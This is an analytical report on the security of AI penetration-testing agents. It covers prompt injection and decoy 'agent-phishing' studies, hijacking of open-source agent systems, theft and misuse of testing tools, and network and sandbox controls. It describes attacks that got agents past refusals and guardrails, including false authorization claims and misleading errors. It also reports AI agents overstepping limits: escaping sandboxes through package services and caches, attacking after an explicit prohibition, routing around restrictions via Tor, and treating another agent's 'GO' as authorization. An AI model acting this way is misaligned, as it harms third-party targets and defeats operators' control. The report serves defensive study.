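*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025), the first detailed study of the problem, used ordinary prompt injection against CAI, an open-source framework for offensive agents. It tested 14 variants of text that asked the agent to run a command, most of them disguised, ten times each. CAI complied in 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%), after about 20 seconds on average. The paper also reports a success rate of 100%, but that figure is the share of variants that worked at least once.

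The disguises did not deter the agent, which decoded hidden text because hidden text on a target looks like a finding. CAI also wrapped incoming text in labels with an instruction to treat it as data, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the labels made the text seem more trustworthy.

They then added four layers of defence:

- a container, which is a packaged environment that separates programs from the rest of the computer
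- a filter that looks for signs of injection in web content before the model reads it
- a block on saving scripts that contain disguised commands
- further checks on the agent's input and output, some of them by another model

With these defences on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added only about 12 milliseconds. However, the filters look for patterns found in those same attacks, so the result is little evidence about attacks that look different. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for CAI's maker, Alias Robotics, agrees with Rynning that the defences are fragile and that each new ability in a model may create a way to bypass them.

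Since then, models have become much better at resisting plain injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those agents were doing ordinary work such as sorting email and fixing code, so the rates may not apply to offensive agents. The contestants also varied in skill, and they could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker normally can't. Even a 0.5% rate could matter for a penetration-testing agent, because one hostile server may answer hundreds of its requests.

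### A plausible story

An attacker can also compromise the agent's environment without planting instructions for the agent to follow. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers with no text telling the agent what to do. Each decoy offered a program that seemed necessary for finishing the test, in surroundings that made it believable. The agents downloaded the program, inspected it, judged it safe and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the environment where the agents ran their commands.

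The researchers call this agent-phishing, after the emails that trick people into opening a harmful attachment. A filter for injected instructions can't catch it, because there are none. The agents' inspection of the program also failed, because they looked for code with an obviously malicious purpose. The program did what its documentation described, but it contained a dangerous flaw of a kind that honest developers also make.

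To measure how often this works, the team rebuilt ten offensive agents in a common framework, keeping each one's own instructions and tools. They ran every agent with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against three decoys. The agents ran the program in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test, so every agent that began the test ran the program.

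This rate would probably be lower on a real network. The decoy was the entire target, so the agent had nothing else to work on. The researchers also controlled the whole server, whereas an outsider who can only post a product review controls much less of what the agent sees. Newer models may recognize the deception more often, as they do with plain injections. All four researchers also work for Cracken, which sells its own offensive AI system and so has an interest in showing the weaknesses of free ones.

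But other teams have since found much the same problem in ARTEX, a penetration-testing tool that criminals also use. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked by Its Own Targets* (2026) describes tests by NebuSec, a San Francisco security company. ARTEX executed NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 runs against six decoys, and in all eight runs against a seventh. NebuSec also planted eight plain injections, and ARTEX downloaded seven of them but did not act on any.

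The same tool resisted injected instructions and was still fooled by a believable setting, which is good evidence that resistance to injection does not protect an agent from this kind of deception. But NebuSec chose the scenarios, so the 33 of 36 figure does not estimate how many agents a decoy would catch in practice.

Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, recorded one run in which ARTEX correctly judged a remote script unsafe and refused to run it. The server then returned misleading errors that made running the script look like ordinary troubleshooting, and ARTEX ran it, so operators can't assume an agent's first refusal will hold.

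### Twelve systems, and how far a hijacker gets

A hijacker who can run one program inside a sandbox may do little harm, so Pasquini and colleagues examined how much further one could get in 12 popular open-source systems. Their attacker controlled the target and knew nothing about the operator. The researchers switched on the strongest protections each system offered, and assumed that the operator had changed default passwords and cleaned the agent's working environment after every test. Many real operators are probably less careful.

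Most of these systems have two main parts, an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator runs the model's loop and keeps its settings, notes and keys. The worker executes the commands, usually in a container full of attack tools. The researchers looked for five kinds of compromise: running commands on the worker, using it against any target despite the system's guardrails, stealing secrets, keeping control after the worker is reset, and reaching the operator's own machine.

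The first two were possible in all 12 systems. The others varied.

| System | Secrets a hijacker could steal | Control survives a reset | Reaches the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| METATRON, nebula, xalgorix | All | Yes | Yes, at once |
| AIRecon, CAI, DarkMoon, PentAGI, PentestAgent | All | Yes | Yes |
| RedAmon | Model keys and other data | Yes | Its network only |
| PentestGPT | Model keys | Yes | Unclear |
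| ARTEMIS | Model keys | Only through altered notes or similar data | No way found |
| STRIX | None found | No way found | No way found |

It is unclear whether an attacker can gain full control of the operator's machine through PentestGPT. Pasquini and colleagues list nine systems that allow this in their results table but count eight in the text. PentestGPT is probably the difference, since they describe no escape from its container.

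The earlier score of 0 out of 140 guaranteed little for CAI. Pasquini and colleagues gained everything they looked for even with its guardrails switched on. ARTEMIS, which beat nine of ten professionals on the university network, did better than most.

Popularity is a poor guide to a tool's security. STRIX resisted attack best and had the most GitHub stars, almost 26,000. But PentAGI was the second most popular, and following its published quick-start instructions created a container from which a hijacker could take over the host.

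### The flaws they share

METATRON, nebula and xalgorix have no sandbox, so a hijacker only has to deceive the agent once to control the operator's machine. The other nine use containers, but most weaken the isolation that containers provide.

Some setups run the orchestrator and the worker in the same container, which puts keys the worker doesn't need within reach of any hostile code the agent runs. Others separate the two but reconnect them through shared folders that the worker can change, or through internal services that don't require a password. A hijacker can use such a connection to move from the worker to the orchestrator. OpenAI's package service gave its agents a similar route.

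Excess privilege is more understandable, because network scanners need low-level access that containers normally deny and developers have to grant. In every system tested, the worker ran with administrator rights inside its environment. Several developers went further and gave a container full privileges, or control of the software that manages containers on the host, which makes the sandbox nearly pointless.

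Seven of the 12 systems also had guardrails, and all seven failed because they check the actions that the model proposes, while a hijacker who controls the worker can run commands without going through the model. RedAmon, for example, refuses to work on about 150 sensitive domains belonging to governments, financial institutions and others, but nothing checks the traffic that leaves its worker.

ARTEX has a similar gap. Café Security Research, which reviewed its source code without running it, found that ARTEX applies its scope to its own records but not to the commands its agents run. ARTEX also skips its approval step for every agent.

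Pasquini and colleagues propose separating planning from execution and assuming that an attacker will take over the part that executes. They argue that a design that can contain a hijacked agent can also contain one that goes wrong by itself, through a hallucination or a planning error. This seems right for damage outside the permitted targets. The design protects the targets themselves less, because the agent needs to be able to attack them.

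### Memory, tools and other agents

Misleading content can also do harm after the agent has finished reading it. T Y and Nath rate 20 penetration-testing systems on their exposure to six classes of attack. For attacks through what the agent reads during a test, they rate exposure as high for 15 systems and medium for the other five. They based the ratings on published designs and did not attack the systems.

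The first way the harm can last is through the agent's memory. If an attacker gets a false note into that memory, the agent may read it weeks later and trust it as its own. T Y and Nath cite research in which an attacker planted such notes just by sending the agent queries. They rate seven of the 11 multi-agent systems as highly exposed to attacks on memory and stored knowledge, but only one of the nine single-agent systems, most of which keep no lasting memory. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that a person could feasibly approve each new note, because agents write them so often. They advise carrying as little as possible from one test to the next.

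Tools add another weakness because the agent relies on their descriptions and output. An attacker who alters a tool's description can change which tool the agent chooses. Some attacks combine several steps that are each harmless alone, so checking each step separately will miss them.

Agents working together can spread a mistake. If one sub-agent reads a trap and reports it as a finding, the agent that plans the attack may assign others to follow it up. Something similar happened with OpenAI's agents when one took another's "GO" as authorization.

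T Y and Nath rate 10 of the 11 multi-agent systems as highly exposed to attacks on coordination. The exception is Incalmo, the only one of the 11 with no high rating in any class. Its model chooses from a limited set of high-level actions, so the rigid plan that made it stall on the university network may also make it harder to mislead.

Ratings based on an agent's design can go out of date quickly. T Y and Nath rate PentestGPT's exposure to memory attacks as low and to tool attacks as medium, partly because it keeps no lasting memory and a person approves its commands. The version that Pasquini and colleagues tested kept a lasting memory and ran commands without a person's approval, and a hijacker could retain control of it from one test to the next.

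### What a hijacker gains

Whoever takes over the agent most immediately gains credentials, including the keys the operator uses to pay for the AI model, keys for commercial attack software, and any accounts the operator supplied for the test. In the ARTEX tests, NebuSec's code ran with administrator rights in the same container as the operator's passwords and keys, but neither NebuSec nor Baldur Security showed a way to get from the container to the host.

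The agent's records may be worth more to an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues could reach secrets in 11 of the 12 systems, including logs and findings from earlier tests in many of them. RedAmon gave its worker an internal key that unlocked the saved conversations of every user on the platform, including their targets and any passwords they had typed.

Suppose a consultancy uses one such installation for all its clients. An intruder on the first client's server hijacks the agent and keeps control after the test ends. When the consultancy tests a second client, the intruder can read the weaknesses the agent finds before that client has had time to repair them.

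A hijacker also gains a trusted place from which to attack. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attacker who uses the operator's machine to attack unrelated victims, such as government websites, so that the attacks appear to come from the operator. Their attacker's target was remote, but someone who hijacked an agent inside the organization's own network would also gain the agent's position behind the firewall.

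### Decoys that catch authorized testers

Defenders can use the same weaknesses against criminals' agents. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) proposed doing this with prompt injection. Their system, Mantis, sets up decoy services that look easy to attack and puts injections into their replies. They hoped to make automated attacks so unpredictable that attackers would need people again, which would raise the cost. In the 2026 study, Pasquini and colleagues report that such injections mostly fail against modern models. They released a successor, BlackSea, that uses their newer deception techniques.

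Agents seem to find decoys easily. Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud (*ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*). The decoys were canaries, which raise an alarm when anyone uses them. ARTEX touched at least one in every run, usually within five minutes.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) predicts that defences that manipulate attacking agents will become more important as those agents improve. But a decoy works the same way on an authorized agent as on a criminal's. If the authorized agent triggered an ordinary canary, it would only cause a false alarm, but a decoy like those in Mantis could disrupt the test or take over the agent.

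For most tests, the operator can prevent a takeover by giving the defenders the addresses of the agent's machines, as NIST recommends. That won't work in the European tests of banks, where the control team keeps the test secret from the defenders. The control team would have to find out before the test whether the bank uses decoys that counterattack.

### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone hijacking a working test agent outside research. The takeovers of CAI, ARTEX and the 12 open-source systems were all demonstrations.

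The lack of reported hijackings is weak evidence that they don't happen, because an operator could easily miss one. Pasquini and colleagues found that neither the orchestrator nor the operator's screen would show a hijacker using the worker. To see it, the operator would have to read the worker's raw system logs, which users of these tools don't normally do. The agent's final report may not reveal the hijacking either. In most scenarios of the injection competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's answer gave no sign of it, and 8,648 attacks succeeded.

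## How have security-testing tools been stolen or misused?

Unlike hijacking, repurposing has happened many times outside research, and it long predates AI agents. Spies and criminals have stolen attack tools from the organizations that built them, bought them from a trusted insider, and copied or downloaded tools made for legitimate testers. Others have posed as legitimate testers to get an AI system to attack for them.

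### Tools stolen from their owners

In December 2020, the American security company FireEye announced that hackers working for a foreign government had broken into its network and stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers. The tools ranged from small scripts for surveying a network to complete attack frameworks, but none exploited a flaw that was still secret. With the announcement, FireEye published more than 300 detection rules to help other companies' security software recognize the stolen tools. It also listed 16 known flaws that organizations should repair to make the tools less effective. At the time, FireEye had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools.

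The rules also made the tools less useful to FireEye's own testers, but that was probably a minor drawback. FireEye had written the tools and knew which ones the thieves had, so it could tell defenders exactly what to look for.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of more dangerous tools. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing attack software that researchers traced to the agency. In April 2017, the group released EternalBlue, code that exploits a flaw in how Windows shares files. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

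Many organizations had not installed the patch by May 12, when WannaCry began to spread. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

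The NSA made EternalBlue for espionage, not for testing, and nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got it, though an insider may have helped them. The case still matters for any organization that keeps a list of its own weaknesses, because a stolen attack keeps working until the victim installs the patch. Many of WannaCry's victims had not done so two months after the patch was released.

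### Tools sold by a trusted insider

Peter Williams, the former general manager of a US defense contractor, misused his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components from about 2022 to 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The company meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies. CyberScoop identifies the contractor as Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of L3Harris.

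Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government. He signed several contracts for a payment on delivery and further payments for continuing support.

Prosecutors charged Williams with two counts of theft of trade secrets, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He pleaded guilty to both on October 29, 2025. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Williams also received three years of supervised release and had to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewelry. On the same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker.

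Williams admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million, while the sales were worth at most $4 million to him. At the time of the plea, the US Attorney in Washington said that foreign attackers had probably used the exploits against many victims, but the Justice Department's announcements do not name any.

FireEye could warn defenders soon after it discovered the theft of its tools. Williams's thefts continued for about three years, so the broker's customers had a long time to use the exploits before anyone could respond.

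### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that red teams use to control machines they have broken into. Its maker, Fortra, vets customers before selling it, but criminals have used unlicensed copies for years, often to prepare ransomware attacks. Microsoft linked ransomware spread with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in more than 19 countries.

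In March 2023, a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security association for the health sector, permission to disrupt the servers behind unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led a police operation against the copies, called Operation Morpheus. In one week, police reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took 593 of them offline. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years.

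Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and some criminals may have hidden their copies better or switched tools. But 593 of 690 is a good result for a week's work. The campaign had an advantage because Cobalt Strike has an owner who can sue over unlicensed copies. Free tools lack this protection because an open-source license lets anyone copy the program, including people who will later use it to commit crimes.

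### Talk about AI tools, and confirmed attacks

Early reports about criminals and AI testing tools described more discussion than actual attacks. In September 2025, the security company Check Point described posts on criminal forums about HexStrike AI, an open-source program that connects language models to attack tools. Forum users discussed using it on newly announced flaws in Citrix network equipment. Some claimed to have succeeded, but Check Point did not confirm any break-ins.

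In the same month, the security company Straiker warned that Villager, a tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, could become the next Cobalt Strike. Villager had about 10,000 downloads from PyPI in two months. But students, researchers and automated copying services also download such tools, and Straiker did not connect Villager to a particular attack.

By late 2026 there was better evidence that intruders used tools of this kind. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the penetration-testing company TrustedSec, cites Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which draws on investigations of real intrusions. TrustedSec says that HexStrike AI appears in the same reporting, but the specific examples TrustedSec gives all involve ARTEX. The evidence that intruders used HexStrike AI is therefore stronger than in 2025 but still much weaker than the evidence for ARTEX.

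ARTEX is the penetration-testing tool that NebuSec and Baldur Security hijacked in their tests. It is unrelated to ARTEMIS, the research system from the university network. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that a planning agent divides the user's objective into tasks for other agents, which need little human input once they start. A Chinese developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and intended it for authorized tests, but reports of attackers using it appeared within weeks.

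Attackers were using ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, by August 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it.

| Campaign | Reported scale | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at ConnectWise's cloud backup service | More than 2,250 customer accounts | Accounts that the break-in gave access to, according to the FBI |
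| Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to the Chinese state | About 140 of more than 200 targets | Confirmed break-ins, and others in which CrowdStrike has moderate confidence |
| Attacks on South Korean financial institutions | About 67,000 people | People whose personal information the attackers took |

The first two numbers may be misleading. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise break-in to a group it calls Storm-0940. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) describes the 2,250 as accounts the attackers tried to sign in to. If that is right, they may have entered far fewer.

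The figure of 140 comes from Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), which is based on CrowdStrike's findings. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports only nine organizations where the attackers are known to have done something further once inside. Both figures can be correct, since an attacker can open a way into a system and leave it for later. Nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions, but 140 better indicates how quickly ARTEX can find a way in.

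CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human attacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. The company counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its counts include only attacks it can detect. But the FBI also reports that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

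Because it works quickly, ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which gives defenders a chance to notice it, although they may have little time to act. According to the FBI's alert, ordinary security software also blocked attempts to move to the servers that control a Windows network.

### Why withdrawing ARTEX did not stop it

On October 8, ARTEX's developer denied any involvement in the attacks, stopped updating the project and removed it from public view. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later, according to CrowdStrike's dates. Anyone who already had a copy of ARTEX could still use and share it.

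The FBI says that modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition of ARTEX remained available. Researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, though some may belong to honest testers. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions, some under new names that a detection rule looking only for "ARTEX" would miss.

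The copies in circulation also endangered people who wanted a tool for legitimate work. According to YAC News, one ready-to-run package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden backdoor that let outsiders control the machine running it. Researchers found 62 installations reachable from the internet between November 2 and 4, but they found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

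An organization that installed this package to test itself would have given an outsider control of a machine holding attack tools and perhaps credentials. The outsider would not have needed to trick the agent through the system it was testing. Operators should therefore get an agent from a source they can verify and check that the copy is unaltered, even when the software is free and popular.

### Attackers who claim to be testers

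AI systems have created a way to misuse a testing tool without stealing or copying it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The group's operators told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

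Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The model sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results, much as the university researchers had to check ARTEMIS's results. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published few technical details that outsiders could use to verify its claims.

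A false claim of authorization works because the model cannot see a signed contract or call the target's owner, and an honest tester would begin with the same claim. Refusing every such request would make the model useless for penetration testing, but accepting them all would let anyone use it for crime.

Attackers can misuse some models by falsely claiming to do penetration testing. The FBI says that the DeepSeek models popular with ARTEX users show no observable guardrails when the user describes the work this way. Requiring proof of authorization can prevent more misuse than relying on the user's word. AWS requires customers to prove that they own a website before its Security Agent will test it, but a researcher found a way around that check.

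### What Richard Fan found in AWS's agent

Security researcher Richard Fan got AWS's AI penetration-testing agent to test websites he did not control. He exploited a flaw in how AWS used DNS, the internet's directory of names, to verify website ownership. According to IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves from such misuse and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards.

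AWS's agent was attacking targets that its user had entered and the service had approved, so this was not overreach. A better-behaved model would not have helped much, because it would have had no reason to think the approval was wrong.

Fan found other problems too. tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, an issue of a security newsletter from March 2026, summarizes them:

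- The agent had more privileges than it needed. Fan got it to run his commands in its own sandbox, then reached the machine that hosted the sandbox and that machine's cloud credentials.
- The agent sometimes used a destructive method when a harmless one would have done, such as trying to delete a database table to prove that a flaw existed.
- When a test application exposed users' passwords, the agent copied them into its report without hiding them.

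AWS says in its security guidance that it instructs the agent to cause as little impact as possible, for example by reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table. Fan saw the agent do almost exactly what AWS says it should avoid. The guidance may describe a later version of the agent than the one Fan tested. If not, this is another case of a model that did not always follow its instructions.

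Little has been published about AWS's repairs. According to tl;dr sec, Fan found five flaws but discussed only four because AWS had not yet fixed the fifth. This suggests that AWS had dealt with the other four by March, but neither tl;dr sec nor IANS describes any of the fixes. Customers could check whether reports still contain passwords by running the agent on an application with invented accounts and reading the report.

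### The exposed source archives

In September 2026, AWS announced two more flaws, this time in software that customers use to send their code to the agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) reports that a plugin and a connecting program did not check who owned the online storage they used for the code. An outsider who had claimed that storage could have received a customer's private source code archive, including any credentials in it and a record of how the customer's systems were set up.

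AWS fixed both programs and told customers to install the new versions. Updating does not recover storage that an outsider has already claimed, so AWS also advised customers to check that the storage belongs to their own account. In its bulletin, AWS credited an outside researcher, Nadav Claude Cohen, with finding the problem but did not say whether anyone had exploited it.

These flaws affected even customers who used the agent only to review source code. These customers had to put a copy of their code somewhere new for the review, and a thief who got that copy would not have needed to attack the agent or the customer's network.

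### What a thief would want from an internal agent

An internal agent's code is probably the least valuable thing to steal from it, because ARTEX and many other harnesses are free to download and anyone can rent a capable model. Williams's exploits were worth millions because few people had anything like them. An internal agent's record of its organization's weaknesses is valuable for the same reason, since a thief cannot download it anywhere else.

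AWS's product shows how much these records can contain. AWS says each finding comes with a reproducible exploit path, meaning the steps that worked. These steps help developers confirm and repair the flaw, but they would also let a thief repeat the attack. Customers can download a PDF report that includes the findings, the methods used and the scope of the test. A reader could work out from the scope which systems nobody tested.

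The blog post *AWS Security Agent のペネトレーションテスト実行ログを CloudWatch Logs で確認してみた* (いわさ, 2026) reports that the logs of an AWS Security Agent test contained the agent's reasoning and all the code it had written. Operators need such logs to investigate an agent that goes wrong, but anyone who can read them can reuse the code. The logs therefore need at least as much protection as the final report.

Stolen findings can still help an attacker, even though an agent like ARTEX can produce new ones cheaply. ARTEX makes thousands of attempts that defenders may notice, while a thief with a report can go straight to a weakness that works. The report may also include weaknesses in systems behind the firewall, which an internal agent tested using accounts that an outsider does not have. An attacker's own agent could not find those weaknesses until it had broken in.

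The number of weaknesses on the list depends on how quickly the organization repairs them. If, for example, an agent confirms five weaknesses a week and the staff take six weeks to repair each one, the records describe about 5 × 6 = 30 working ways into the organization at any time. If repairs took two weeks, there would be about ten. With an annual test, the list is longest just after the test and shrinks as the staff make repairs. Continuous testing keeps adding new weaknesses, so the list always contains some that a thief could use.

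The risk that someone will steal the agent's findings is a reason to test no faster than staff can make repairs. If the agent finds five weaknesses a week and staff can fix three, the list of unfixed weaknesses that a thief could use grows by two each week. Testing is still worthwhile because the weaknesses would exist without the agent.

Detection rules like FireEye's help other organizations recognize a stolen tool, but they would not work after a theft of findings, because a stolen report may describe only ordinary weaknesses, such as a forgotten admin page with a weak password. The operator would have to fix every open weakness in the report and replace every credential. To do that quickly, it would need its own copy of what the thief took, stored where neither the thief nor the agent could alter it.

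The operator can also reduce what a thief could steal. A report can identify an exposed password by its account and the file where it was found, without including the password itself. Once a later test confirms a repair, the operator can delete the attack code and keep a short description. The operator should also move finished reports to where the agent cannot access them, so that someone who hijacks the agent cannot read them.

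None of this would stop someone like Williams, who had a legitimate reason to be on the network that held the exploits. Developers have to read the findings to fix the flaws, and a PDF is easy to copy. But a developer who maintains the payroll application needs only the payroll findings. If the operator gives each team its own findings instead of circulating one complete report, a dishonest employee can sell only a small part of them.

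## Which technical limits keep an agent in scope?

The most reliable limits are those the model cannot change, such as network rules, expiring credentials, and a working environment that the operator destroys after each test. Instructions help, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after an explicit prohibition, and someone who hijacks an agent can ignore its instructions. Technical limits also reduce what an agent finds, because it can't report a weakness it couldn't reach.

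### Scope enforced by the network

The basic limit is a list of addresses the agent may contact. All traffic from the agent's machine goes through an egress proxy, a separate program that forwards requests to listed addresses and drops the rest. Pasquini and colleagues place the proxy outside the worker, which runs the agent's commands, and store the list with the orchestrator, which does the planning. A hijacker who controls the worker can run any command there but can't reach unlisted addresses. Only a person may approve changes to the list.

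Pasquini and Bazyli's general rule is that the model should never decide when to enforce a policy. Some coding agents break this rule by running commands in a sandbox but letting the model choose to rerun a command outside it after an error.

Blocking internet access at the network level would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, in which agents could get online even though the prompt said there was no internet access. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped. It paused its cyber evaluations and later resumed them with additional controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* describes one of these controls, a check before each run for ways out of the sandbox.

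Such a check can give false confidence. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service, Artifactory, agents tried three times on July 6 to reach outside addresses through it. All three attempts failed, which might have suggested that the repair had worked, but a day and a half later agents got out through Artifactory.

A list of permitted addresses is also safer than a list of forbidden ones. In the AI Security Institute's worst run, Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some network restrictions on GitHub. A list of forbidden sites stops this only if someone thought to include Tor.

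Companies that sell these agents describe similar limits. Shah, in *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design*, writes that Aikido's network controls cover web traffic and DNS lookups, so its agents can't look up the address of an unapproved site. In one test, the controls blocked an agent that was about to reach production servers. Shah calls this proof that the guardrails work. The test is good evidence that they stopped that one request, but Shah doesn't say how often Aikido's agents have reached something they shouldn't have.

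An agent without open internet access can't look up the manual for an unfamiliar program or download a tool it needs. The operator can install tools beforehand but will sometimes miss one the agent needs. The agent also can't follow a weakness into a supplier's system, as a real attacker would.

An address list can't control what the agent does at a permitted address. Aikido uses what Shah calls soft boundaries for cases such as a login portal, which the agent must reach to sign in but must not attack. Only an instruction to the agent protects the portal. In the payroll example, a separate program signs in for the agent. This removes the need for a soft boundary but leaves the login process untested.

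### OpenAI's and AISI's new network rules

OpenAI's outbound network controls worked once in July, against an agent that had taken control of its sandbox's virtual machine. A rule enforced inside the virtual machine would probably have failed, because the agent could have changed it.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system, while containers share their host's kernel, the core of its operating system. An agent in a virtual machine is therefore less likely to escape through a flaw in the host's kernel.

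Each of these workloads also has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines that hosts it. An agent that defeats the first layer still has to get past the second. Gateways and independent firewalls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits or opening a new route out.

None of this would help if a package service could still carry requests past both layers, so OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can reach. High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, even through another service, except for a cache of web content that some tasks need.

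Agents can also reach the internet through a cache. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research run used OpenAI's web cache to set up a relay on Hugging Face and sent a web search through it. A cache that serves only saved pages should be safer than one that fetches new pages on request. OpenAI still allows live fetching for its other research workloads, case by case. It was still making some of these changes when it described them, and it gave no results from testing the new design.

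AISI is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default. It also wants to limit in advance what an agent could do if it tried to exceed its task, arguing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Fine-grained rules take work because somebody has to know beforehand which sites a test needs. Rules that permit whole sites can still be too coarse. Agents have good reasons to download tools from GitHub, but Mythos 5 also proposed malicious code and created fake accounts there. The proxy therefore has to distinguish downloading from publishing.

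### Checking who owns a target

A list of permitted addresses works only if the operator knows who owns them. Before a test, AWS requires customers to prove they control a website, either by adding a code to its DNS records or by publishing one on the site. AWS's network then blocks requests to anything the customer hasn't listed.

Richard Fan got around the DNS version of this check. Even a check that works proves only control of the site, not permission to attack it. An employee who can edit the company's DNS records could pass without asking anyone. AWS makes customers responsible for having authorization for every system the test may affect.

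A check made when the test is set up can also go out of date. Cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, and a marketing department may move a website to a supplier without telling the security team. The harness should therefore look up each target again just before the agent first contacts it and compare the result with the operator's inventory.

The security company Rapid7 checks even more often. According to its *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026), the system its internal red team uses compares every action with the authorized scope before carrying it out. Agents report anything they discover outside that scope but never probe it.

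An ownership check would have caught the attack by Opus 4.7, since the company with the matching name had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5's malicious package is a harder case because nobody owned the package name, so a search for an owner would have found no conflict. The harness also has to treat unclaimed names as out of scope.

Operators can have the same problem on a replica if its documents mention invented websites or packages. They can give the invented websites endings such as .test or .invalid, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. They can register the invented package names themselves before the test.

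Strict ownership checks make it harder to test forgotten machines, which are among the most useful things a penetration test finds. An old server like the one that only ARTEMIS broke into may be missing from the organization's records. If the agent reports such a machine and waits, the operator learns that it exists, but testing may be delayed for days while staff work out who owns it.

### Keeping the planner apart from the worker

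To limit the damage from a hijacking, Pasquini and colleagues propose keeping all passwords and keys off the worker and having the operator treat everything on it as public. If a tool needs a key, its requests go through the orchestrator, so the key never reaches the worker.

The worker and the orchestrator share no folders and have only two connections between them. One carries commands and their output, and the other carries files. Files from the worker arrive in an isolated folder, where a program or a person can inspect them before anyone uses them.

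Even ordinary text from the worker may be hostile. If the orchestrator passes it to a program that treats part of it as a command, the hijacker can move from the worker to the orchestrator. Pasquini and colleagues therefore want the orchestrator to run as few tools as possible itself. The operator's staff are also at risk if they open a file from the worker on an office computer.

Network scanners need extra privileges, so Pasquini and colleagues put each one in its own container. In that container, the model can choose common scan settings but can't run its own code, and the interface leaves out options that would run custom scripts. Without those scripts, the agent may miss weaknesses that a standard scan doesn't detect.

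The operator should destroy the worker after each test and start the next one from a clean copy. This removes anything a hijacker left on the worker, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents on July 19, which found what they needed in Artifactory. The cleaning has to cover every service the agent could write to. After each clean start, the agent also has to rediscover the network's layout, which adds more work for an operator that tests continuously.

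Aikido gives every agent its own sandbox, even with 250 agents running at once, so one agent's mistake can't affect the others. This should also make it harder for agents to build a message board, as long as they have no shared service to write to. Agents can still combine their findings, but only through the planner.

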